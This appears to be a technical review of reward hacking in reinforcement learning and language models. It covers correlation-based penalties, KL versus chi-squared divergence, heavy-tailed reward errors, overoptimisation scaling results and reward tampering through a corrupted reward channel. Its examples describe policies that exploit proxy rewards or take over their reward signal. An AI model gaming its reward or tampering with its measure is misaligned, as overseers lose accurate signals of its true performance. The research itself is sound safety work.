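A low enough mean squared error is enough to protect against extreme behaviour if the data cover every pair. When the base policy spends at least a share m of its time at each pair, an error of size d at any one pair adds at least m × d² to the mean squared error. If films are the rarest at 1% and the mean squared error is 0.0001, no single error can exceed 0.1, so by the uniform bound no reversed pair can lose more than 2. How low the error has to be therefore depends on how rare the rarest behaviour in the data is, which a developer can't tell from the average alone.

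### Does the penalty work in practice?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in the traffic simulation, in simulations of a pandemic and of insulin dosing, in a small gridworld, and on a language model. Some of the base policies imitated a standard model of human driving, an insulin controller, or a mixture of hand-written and real government lockdown strategies. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage that restrictions cause. For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and the true reward was one with 8 billion.

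In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone produced a lower true return than the base policy did. The table gives the median true return over five runs, at the best strength for each type of penalty. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands, and higher is better.

| | Base policy | No penalty | Best penalty on action probabilities | Best penalty on occupancies | Trained on the true reward |
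|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same | not attempted |

Policies trained with the occupancy penalty beat the base policy in every setting. Chi-squared was the better divergence in most cases, but the best pandemic result came from a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty on occupancies, which scored −10.24 against −10.68 for chi-squared. In the language model experiment, chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81. Another model compared the trained models' answers with the base model's and preferred those from the chi-squared runs between 52% and 54% of the time, but preferred those from one of the five KL runs only 12% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a language model on the "true" reward,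 an 8-billion-parameter judge, because they found that it was only a better proxy and that enough optimisation could hack it too.

These results make the method look better than it is in one respect, because choosing the best penalty strength required knowing the true return. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* makes this criticism. It matters because the results are sensitive to the strength chosen. In the traffic simulation, a quarter of the best chi-squared strength gave a median of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. Half the best strength gave a good median of −1.35, but the runs varied so widely that some must have failed badly.

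In the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, the chi-squared penalty worked best at λ = 0.2σ, which the theorem prescribes only if the correlation is 0.98. At a lower correlation, a policy can do well on the objective with this penalty without any guaranteed gain. The strongest penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, λ = σ, is cautious enough for any correlation. Yet with that penalty on state-action occupancies, the insulin policy's median was −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. Exact maximisation could not have produced this, since staying at the base policy was always an option. The likely causes are imprecise training and errors in the divergence estimate, which comes from a trained classifier. The experiments are good evidence that occupancy penalties help, but weaker evidence that a developer who doesn't know the true reward can obtain the theorem's guarantee.

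### Why similar actions can lead to different lives

Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, the KL divergence between the trained model's answers and the base model's. They apply it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements. In a task with many steps, the corresponding penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in each state, averaged over the states visited.

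A KL penalty can miss a large change in behaviour. Suppose a class works normally until the teacher hands out the answer book, after which the pupils never work again. From then on, marks are higher but understanding is lower. Under the base policy, the teacher has a 1% chance of handing out the book each week, and a new policy raises this to 2%. With γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time after the book is out rises from 50% to 66%. But in each week before the book is out, the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is only about 0.004.

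The gap widens as the horizon gets longer. Suppose the base policy's weekly chance is 1 − γ and the new policy's is twice that. As γ approaches 1, the divergence shrinks towards zero, but the share of time after the book is out stays at about a half under the base policy and about two thirds under the new one. Theorem A.5 in *Correlated Proxies* uses this construction to show that, for every correlation below 1, every penalty from a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, and every way of scaling it, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised proxy and lowers the true return. Comparing occupancies avoids the problem because they reflect where the small changes lead.

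The insulin simulation is similar. The trained policy saves money by giving slightly less insulin at each step. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but the small reductions accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. None of the penalties on action probabilities raised the median true reward above the base policy's.

For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty coincide. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset and the answer is the only action, so nothing the model does can change which states it reaches. The KL versions also agree if each word counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of words leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as a state. If the state includes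 the whole history, the probabilities of a tool's replies cancel out when comparing the two policies, and the summed KL divergences still agree. They can differ if the state is a summary that many histories lead to, such as the current condition of a database.

(KL also grows more slowly than chi-squared when a policy moves into rare territory. For the teacher who switches from 1% films to nothing else, KL is 4.6 and chi-squared is 99.)

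### The worst reward that fits the evidence

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* starts from the same definition but trains the policy against the worst true reward with the stated correlation. The worst case has a simple form. Write the standardised true reward as

Z = r Z̃ + √(1 − r²) × W,

where W is everything in the true reward that the proxy misses. Under the base policy, W has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with Z̃. The new policy's true gain is then rΔ̃ plus √(1 − r²) times its average of W. The policy has moved a distance √χ² from the base, of which Δ̃ lies in the proxy's direction, so by Pythagoras √(χ² − Δ̃²) lies in other directions. In the worst case, W points exactly the wrong way along that remainder:

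Δ ≥ r Δ̃ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − Δ̃²).

For a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.8, this bound guarantees a true-reward gain of at least 0.92 at a divergence of 4, where the earlier bound guaranteed 0.75. At a divergence of 16, the guaranteed minimum is −0.70 instead of −0.75. No better bound is possible from the correlation, proxy gain and divergence alone, because some true reward with that correlation attains this one.

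Squaring and rearranging shows that the new bound is positive exactly when Δ̃/√χ² exceeds √(1 − r²), which is also the condition for the old one. The two bounds therefore rule out hacking for the same policies, and the new one improves only the size of the guaranteed gain. Maximising the new bound can still lead to a different policy. For example, the teacher with marks of 3, 2 and 4 would show films 4% of the time instead of 5%, for a true return of 28.8 instead of 28.6.

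In the paper's tests in the same five environments, the new method's policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's and were competitive on the actual true return. For the traffic and pandemic simulations, the paper also draws 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. The new policies' returns were generally higher on average and less variable.

However, the worst-case scores exclude runs in which the policy visited state-action pairs that the base policy never visits, where the worst-case reward has no lower limit. The researchers reported the time spent at such pairs separately. They attributed these visits partly to the network that estimates how far the policy has moved from the base policy, which the earlier method had trained too little. Training it more thoroughly made the visits much rarer. They detected none in the pandemic and insulin simulations,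 but they acknowledge that the network may have missed them.

They chose the correlation r by trying several values for each environment, rather than measuring it, and kept the value that gave the best worst-case result: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin and 0.4 for the language model. Setting r too high invalidates the guarantee, but setting it too low is safe because the bound rises with r for any policy with a positive proxy gain.

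A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This excludes far-fetched rewards and shows which features a policy is most vulnerable to. This version's advantage shrank when the evaluation used features missing in training. In the traffic simulation, for example, the true reward depends on commute time, but the proxy uses speed instead.

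### Which effects the criterion covers

Laidlaw and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy but don't say which of the four effects their definition covers, so the verdicts here follow from the definitions and the theorem. The theorem divides the danger into two factors: √(1 − r²), which measures how imperfect the proxy is on ordinary behaviour, and √χ², which measures how far the policy departs from that behaviour.

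The regressional effect appears mostly in the first factor. For the scholarship pupils, understanding accounted for 80% of the variance in marks, so r² = 0.8 and r = 0.89. A gain of one standard deviation in marks then means an expected gain of 0.89 standard deviations in understanding, the same shrinkage as before. Definition 4.2 doesn't count this as hacking, because understanding still improves, though by less than marks do. Fixed errors in a reward model become hacking only if they lower the policy's true reward below that of the base policy. How likely this is depends heavily on how common extreme errors are, but a positive bound rules it out. A proxy that inflates every reward by 25% has a correlation of 1 with the true reward and passes, as it did under the earlier criteria. The model again excludes fresh mean-zero noise at each visit, although a developer who estimates r from noisy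 rewards will underestimate it and err on the side of caution.

For extremal effects, the criterion improves on the angle because the developer doesn't need to know how bad the proxy is in states the base policy rarely visits. Errors in those states already contribute to r in proportion to how often the base policy visits them, and a policy that visits them much more often has a larger χ² divergence from the base policy.

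The theorem applies only to policies that stay within what the base policy does. If the base teacher never shows films, the marks agree perfectly with understanding, so r = 1 and λ = σ√(1 − r²) = 0. With no penalty, a teacher who maximises the marks shows films all year. Only the theorem's side condition rules this teacher out, so a developer who implements the formula without that condition has no protection.

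Definition 4.2 also excludes extremal losses when the result stays above the threshold. If understanding rises from 24.75 to 29 and then falls to 26 as training continues, Karwowski and colleagues would record a drop, but the definition would not count it as a problem.

Causal Goodhart effects fit the framework unusually well, because an intervention can undermine a correlation observed under the base policy. If a few teachers were already handing out solution cards under that policy, the cards have slightly lowered r, and a policy of handing them to everyone has a large χ² divergence from it. The proof doesn't depend on why the two rewards disagree, so the bound holds whether the cause is an error in the answer key or a solution card.

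This criterion requires both rewards to be fixed functions of the state and action, so, like the earlier criteria, it misses tampering that leaves no trace in the state. One of the five environments, a gridworld, includes a mild form of tampering, a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. This does show up in the state, which records that the robot is standing in the sprinkler.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe hacking as a breakdown of correlation, but their Definition 4.2 doesn't depend on the correlation after training. The reading programme destroyed the correlation but isn't hacking. Hacking can also occur while the correlation remains, for example if a trained teacher's weeks vary at random between 5 marks with 0 understanding and 6 marks with 1 understanding. The two rewards still rise and fall together, but both kinds of week have a lower true reward than the base teacher's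 average of about 2.5.

The conclusions about adversarial effects are the same as for the angle. The trained agent's aims don't affect the bound, but an agent that behaves differently in trials can make χ² look smaller than it is. The model doesn't include publishers who respond to the choice of proxy.

### Does a poor base policy set the bar too low?

Suppose the base policy is a boat that steers at random and finishes one race in a hundred. If training on bonus points produces a boat that mostly circles but finishes two races in a hundred, it isn't hacking under Definition 4.2 because it has beaten the base policy, though most people would say it is. The definition can also classify a policy as hacking when it has exploited nothing. This happens if the base policy is excellent and the trained policy is slightly worse only because it was trained poorly.

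The base policy mattered a lot in the experiments. All three simulations count as successes under Definition 4.2, but the best occupancy penalty closed very different shares of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward: about 85% in the traffic and insulin simulations, and only 21% in the pandemic simulation.

Laidlaw and colleagues give a partial answer. If the base policy's true return is within some distance of the best possible, a policy with a positive bound is closer by at least the amount of the bound. How good that policy is guaranteed to be therefore depends on how good the base policy is. They also prove that the guarantee may offer no way to improve on a bad base policy. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards without doing anything the base policy never does,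 yet no policy has a positive bound. In such an environment, a developer who insists on the guarantee would have to keep the base policy even though a better one is available.

The objection therefore succeeds against Definition 4.2 as a general account of reward hacking, but it is weaker against using the definition as a check before deployment. A hospital that already uses an insulin controller has good reason to ask whether a new one is worse for patients. Someone training a policy for a task that no existing system does well learns little from comparing the policy with an existing system.

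When no high-performing reference policy exists, new information about the true reward is more useful than a penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* addresses this case by keeping the designer's proxy and learning a correction to add to it. In each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected proxy, shows people pairs of episodes, one from that policy and one from the reference policy, and asks which they prefer. It then adjusts the correction to fit their answers.

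With marks of 3, 2 and 4, the first trained policy shows films all year and collects 40 marks, against about 25 for the base teacher. Under the method's model of human preferences, the chance that a judge prefers the ordinary class is 1/(1 + e¹⁵), less than one in a million, yet the judge does prefer it. The correction could fix this by raising the marks for ordinary lessons or lowering them for films. The method favours lowering them for films, on the assumption that most hacking comes from rewards that are too generous, and it also discourages changes to episodes that the proxy already ranked correctly. If the correction takes 3 marks off each week of films, a year of films earns 10, and the next policy trained on these marks only explains. Its true return is 30, well above any the base teacher achieved.

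The method uses the reference policy as a contrast rather than an anchor, so the policy can be poor as long as it makes the exploit look bad. In the reward-hacking simulations, the method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and it needed substantially fewer preferences than those alternatives. The assumption about generous rewards is less helpful with marks of 1, 2 and 0, where the fault is that explaining earns too little. Over successive rounds, the method therefore relaxes its bias towards lowering rewards. It also depends on people recognising the better episode. The correlation criterion has the same requirement, because someone has to judge the true reward to estimate r.

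## When does selecting on a noisy measure do harm?

Two measures can have the same correlation with a goal and still give very different results when someone keeps only the highest scores. The difference lies in how often large errors occur. The papers that study this leave out time steps and policies and go back to a selector who chooses among items. Each item has a goal value G and a measure

M = G + X,

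where X is the error.

### Two errors with the same variance

Suppose G and X are independent and normal with mean zero, G has variance 4, and X has variance 1. The shrinkage formula from the scholarship example predicts a goal of 0.8 × M. An item with a measure of 10 has an expected goal of 8, and an item with a measure of 20 has an expected goal of 16. The selector overrates both, as before, but is right to prefer the second.

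The correlation between goal and measure weakens as selection gets stricter. It is 0.89 across all items, 0.53 among the top 1% and 0.35 among the top millionth, because items that pass a high threshold differ little in their measures. Their average goal value still rises, from 4.8 in the top 1% to 8.9 in the top millionth.

If the error X instead has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², its mean is still 0 and its variance still 1, so the correlation across all items is again 0.89. But this error has a heavy tail. The chance that it exceeds a large x falls only in proportion to 1/x³, whereas normal errors of that size practically never occur. The table gives the average goal among items above a threshold.

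| Threshold on the measure | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal error | 3.9 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 16.2 |
| Heavy-tailed error | 3.8 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

An item can reach a measure of 20 through a very high goal or a very large error. A goal of 16 is eight standard deviations above the mean and occurs in fewer than one in a thousand trillion items, while a heavy-tailed error of 20 occurs in about one in 38,000. So nearly every item above the threshold has an ordinary goal and a huge error. For a high threshold t, the average goal of the selected items is roughly 12/t, which falls towards zero, the average of all items, as t rises.

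*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of the goal and has a heavy tail (in a slightly strengthened sense), and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal falls back to its mean without selection as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit.

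Exponential errors fall between the two results. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with mean 0.1, an item with goal g passes a threshold t above 1 with probability e^(−10(t − g)). Raising t therefore cuts every item's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of items that pass stays the same and their average goal remains at 0.9 however high t is.

When error is independent of the goal, selecting on the measure can be useless, but on average it is no worse than choosing at random. An item with goal value g passes with probability P(X > t − g), where X is the error and t is the threshold. This probability never falls as g rises, so the average goal value of the items that pass is at least the overall average. The same argument covers best-of-n sampling and any other rule that never favours a lower measure. Even heavy-tailed independent error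 therefore doesn't cause hacking on average under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which uses the base policy as the point of comparison. It can still undo the gains from milder selection.

### Which outcomes count as weak or strong?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) classifies outcomes mainly by the correlation between goal and measure among the selected items. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses some of the same terms but defines them mainly by the expected value of the goal.

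| | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Correlation stays positive | Correlation stays positive and the expected goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | (no such category) | Correlation falls to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Correlation is near zero | Expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Correlation is negative | Expected goal approaches its minimum |
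| Infinite | Expected goal falls without limit | (included in strong) |

The normal example is a very weak effect in the 2024 classification and a benign one in the 2025 classification. It also meets the literal 2025 definition of "absent", because the correlation is positive at every threshold and approaches zero only in the limit. The definition presumably means that the correlation stays above some fixed positive value.

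The two papers disagree more seriously about heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, with a density proportional to 1/x^β. Among the items with the highest measures, goal and measure become negatively correlated. Suppose β is 4. Errors above a high threshold then exceed it by half the threshold on average. If an item must have a measure of at least 3 to pass, an item with goal 0 needs an error of at least 3, and such items that pass have an average measure of 4.5. Items with goal 1 need an error of only 2, and those that pass have an average measure of 4. Among the items that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher measures on average.

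This effect is strong by the 2024 definition, yet the expected goal only falls back to 0.5, its value without selection, far above the minimum of 0. The effect is weak by the 2025 definition, and a summary table in Majka and El-Mhamdi's paper lists it as weak. In the text, however, they also equate the strong case with an expected goal that decreases under optimisation, which would make this example strong again. The 2025 definitions are more useful for someone deciding whether to select at all, because the finalists can be no worse than average even when the correlation among them is negative.

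El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rule of thumb that the selected fraction should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across all items. At a correlation of 0.9, this permits choosing roughly the top half, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too cautious for the heavy-tailed example above, where the correlation of 0.89 would permit only the top half, but the average goal value keeps rising until selection narrows to roughly the top 1%. They derived the rule from goals with an upper limit, where errors dominate as soon as the selection threshold passes that limit.

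### When the error depends on the goal

The guarantee that selection does no worse than chance needs independence. Thin tails can't replace it, as a footnote in Kwa and colleagues illustrates. The goal there is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Items with a goal between −1 and 1 have a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other items have no error. The measure is unbiased at every value of the goal, and neither goal nor error has a heavy tail. Still, the expected goal no longer grows without limit, because a large error on an ordinary item is more likely than an extreme goal. (The footnote gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, since the noisy items closest to 1 need the smallest errors to pass, and this advantage grows with the threshold.)

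Selection becomes harmful if the example is changed so that only the items with goals between −3 and −2 have the error. These make up about 2% of all items, so the correlation between goal and measure is 0.96. Yet they make up about nine in ten of the items with a measure above 5, and as the threshold rises, the expected goal of the selected items approaches −2. In the school example, this would happen if marks were accurate for everyone except a few of the weakest pupils, whose marks varied wildly.

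El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal value can be arbitrarily low. The measurement error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is heavier at lower goal values. Stricter selection therefore increasingly favours items with the heaviest-tailed errors, which have the lowest goal values, and the expected goal value of the selected items falls towards minus infinity.

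Majka and El-Mhamdi examine two kinds of dependence more closely. In one, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For high thresholds m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 4 and b = 1, the factor is 0.8 if the error is independent of the true value. A covariance of 1 lowers it to 0.71, because the measure tends to overstate good items. A covariance of −1 raises it to 1, because the measure tends to understate good items by just enough to cancel the positive error otherwise expected among high scores.

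The paper's model section defines the error by G = M + ξ, but its results and proofs use M = G + ξ, as above. A reader who applied the first definition to the results would get the effect of the covariance backwards.

The factor is negative if c is below −a, which the paper rules out by requiring the goal to vary more than the error. Without that requirement, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give a factor of −0.25, so stronger selection steadily lowers the expected goal. But in that case the measure is negatively correlated with the goal even before selection. Under joint normality, the expected goal is a linear function of the measure, so a positively correlated measure remains useful however strongly we select on it.

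According to the paper's abstract, dependence between goal and error doesn't change the kind of effect when both have light tails. The paper proves this only for the jointly normal case, and the example with accurate marks for all but the weakest pupils is a counterexample to the general claim.

The other kind of dependence combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error. The goal is exponential with mean 1, and errors tend to be larger where the goal is smaller:

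P(error > x | G = g) = e^(−g(k − 1)), with k = (x/η)^(b − 1),

where η is the smallest possible error and b sets how fast the tail falls. Averaging over g gives a chance of 1/k that the error exceeds x. Among items whose error does exceed x, the goal is again exponential, but its mean has shrunk from 1 to 1/k. Since a very high measure almost always comes from a very large error, the expected goal above a threshold m is approximately (η/m)^(b − 1), which falls to zero. Zero is the lowest value this goal can take, so the effect is strong by the 2025 definition. With independent errors, the expected goal would have fallen only to the average of 1.

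Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that the decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter. With η = 1 and a threshold of 30, the expected goal is about 0.001 for b = 3 and 0.00004 for b = 4. But these are also the fractions of items that pass the threshold, and fewer items pass when the tail is lighter. Keeping the top thousandth of items gives an expected goal of about a thousandth for either value of b, so a lighter tail doesn't make selection more harmful when the fraction kept is the same.

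### Why a KL penalty may not contain a heavy tail

Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base model. In that case, for any target level of proxy reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

The proof moves a little probability very far out. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. It then exceeds 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average reward by about 15. Its KL divergence is about 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹), less a small correction, or 0.15. If the policy instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers, the gain is again about 15 and the divergence is only 0.0003. With a normal reward of variance 1, a gain of 15 would require a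 divergence of 112. (The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 in the first case and 100 million in the second.)

If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model can't earn much more true reward than the base model does. So a policy can earn enormous proxy reward with almost no gain in true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem also applies to language models, because each new word is just added to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

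The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, possibly along with the true reward. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. Once hacked answers supply most of the reward, a policy can let its ordinary answers get worse and use the divergence this saves for even more extreme hacks.

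The KL penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the base probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(M/β), which equals e^(G/β) × e^(X/β). If X is independent of G, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of G. The policy therefore achieves the same expected goal as one trained on the true reward with the same β, although it moves further from the base model. As β shrinks, the expected goal grows without limit, provided the goal has no upper limit and the tails are thin enough for the average of e^(M/β) to be finite at every β.

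Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion (Starling). They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on written texts looked roughly normal, while Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13, which is far less reward per unit of divergence than ordinary selection gives.

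These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those two models. The errors could still do harm, since a light-tailed reward can contain errors that depend on the goal.

### What happened to language models

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where a "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward, best-of-n sampling followed a slightly different curve from reinforcement learning:

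gold score = d (α − β d),

with d again the square root of the KL divergence, and β d in place of β log d. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to it at e, or about 2.7, times the distance of its peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, and more training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

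Their reading of α as regressional and β as mostly extremal rests partly on the normal model. If independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. It fell, so they concluded that the noise was of another kind or that other effects were present. They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, training a fresh reward model in each of k rounds would raise the final gold score by β d log k. This counteracts the β term but does not change α, so on their reading fresh data would reduce extremal effects but not regressional ones.

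Kwa and colleagues attribute the same fall to dependence between error and true reward, but they acknowledge that the reward models in that experiment may have had heavy-tailed errors. Dependence would also explain why Laidlaw and colleagues' language model ended below its base model when it trained without a penalty. Independent errors can't explain that result if training only shifts probability towards answers with higher scores.

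Later studies found similar curves with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more than a particular formula.

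*Rubric Dropout* (2026) took its reward from rubrics and its gold scores from a different test set. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares language models that judge creative writing with and without reasoning first. On a fixed set of stories, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often. But when the judges supplied the reward for training, those that answered at once produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, while with the non-reasoning judge of the same size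 it peaked at 961. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge was also a trained model, and it agreed with human votes only 79% of the time. Still, the result fits the selection models, in which agreement on ordinary items does little to predict errors among the items with the highest scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true reward a given amount of preference data can buy. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A policy that has learned from N comparisons and has a KL budget of K can gain at most

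σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pN)}),

where p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part limits how selective the policy can be. The other part reflects that the policy knows nothing about answers that never appeared in a comparison, so it can at best pick the top one among those that did.

They tested how the peak gain depends on the number of comparisons, N, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed √(log N), though log N fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Either way, extra data has sharply diminishing returns. Under the square-root law, going from 1,000 to a million comparisons raises √(log N) by only about 41%. The theorem limits the height of the peak but doesn't predict the fall after it.

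*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a result that for a broad class of best-of-n methods, the expected value of the goal inevitably rises and then declines as n grows. This can't be true for every kind of error, because with independent normal errors a larger n always improves the expected value of the goal.

### Noise or unfamiliar territory?

Unlike unhackability, a criterion based on tails can show that a regressional effect is harmless. If the error is independent of the goal and has a thin enough tail, the selector can keep raising the threshold without doing harm.

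But heavy-tailed noise looks much like an extremal effect. In the example with two errors, raising the threshold to about 5 improved the average goal, but raising it further reduced it. A selector who had seen only moderate measures would have had no warning of this reversal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the effect would be regressional based on the formula M = G + X, but could be called extremal based on the graph.

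A reward model's heavy-tailed errors and its extremal errors can be the same errors. The model's error on a given text is fixed, so randomness comes only from sampling texts from a base policy. A heavy tail then means that the base policy occasionally writes a text whose score is far too high. An extremal error means that the score is wrong in a region that nobody has examined. If the base policy rarely reaches that region, the occasional texts with inflated scores are the ones that fall in it.

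The result still depends on the average quality of those texts, which the shape of the tail doesn't determine. If they are as good as the rest on average, selection returns quality to the base level. If they are worse, as when a model has learned to ramble, selection can push quality below that level.

The tail is also hard to measure, for the same reason that extremal effects are hard to foresee. If the base model writes a wildly overrated text once in 100,000 attempts, a sample of 16,000 texts has an 85% chance of containing none, so a developer who infers a thin tail from that sample is extrapolating beyond the data. With 60,000 answers per prompt, the number Gao and colleagues sampled, such a text would appear for nearly half of the prompts.

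### Items that change after selection begins

In all of these models, each item's goal and measure values are fixed before selection, which only determines which items remain. If the school authority chooses among classes and some teachers already hand out solution cards, those classes have large errors. But if the authority gives cards to every class, it changes the distribution of errors, and what it knew about the tail of the old distribution no longer applies. A model of pure selection cannot represent this causal effect.

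A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how an error term can hide the cause of the error. An algorithm recommends content, and the user's tastes drift towards whatever it has shown. The measure predicts user satisfaction but underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measure and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure, 61,099, had a goal value of only 986, while the highest goal value available was 56,539. The simulation includes a feedback loop, but the selector sees only a list of versions with a heavy-tailed error, and cannot tell from the list that the error comes from the algorithm's influence on its users or that a better model of addiction would remove it.

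Adversarial effects are missing for a similar reason. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that they considered no malicious or adversarial player. A publisher who knows the measure can publish books that no earlier sample contained, so the error's tail depends on what the publisher does next. Even a correctly measured thin tail offers little protection, because it makes extreme errors rare only under random sampling. The base model would almost never produce the best string that Kwa and colleagues found, which is why using it requires so much KL divergence. Someone who can submit text directly to the reward model can use that string without any such divergence.

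## Which definitions recognise interference with the measure itself?

A teacher who alters the register to credit herself with 5 extra marks a week can meet every criterion discussed so far, as long as the state doesn't record the alteration. Those criteria compare two fixed rewards, and she has changed how the authority calculates one of them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing the function. A formal description of tampering has to separate the reward the designers intended from the reward the agent receives.

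### Rewards that arrive corrupted

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat the difference as corruption. Their corrupt reward process is a Markov decision process in which each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s)).

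In most states, C leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C returns 1 there regardless of the true reward. C can also describe a software bug, a deceived supervisor or an agent that has taken over its own reward channel.

One could equally write down the observed reward directly, so the model contains the same two rewards, R and R̃, as the earlier ones. It differs in what the agent knows, since the agent sees only observed rewards but has to do well by the true ones. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy would get if the true reward were known from the start.

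If every corruption function C is possible, no agent can guarantee low regret. A robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes, for example, can't rule out that the rewards for cakes are the corrupt ones. To see why regret can't be kept low, take any true reward R, replace it with 1 − R, and change C so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true returns over t steps add up to t. If the best and worst possible returns in the first world are M and m, the best return in the second is t − m. An agent that earns G in the first world has a regret of M − G there and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Since M − m is the worst policy's regret in the first world, choosing the world where it is largest gives Theorem 11, which states that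 every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that designers can guarantee that some states are safe, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also considered the uniform bound discussed earlier, under which the observed reward is never off by more than a small ε, but rejected it because all of their examples violate it.

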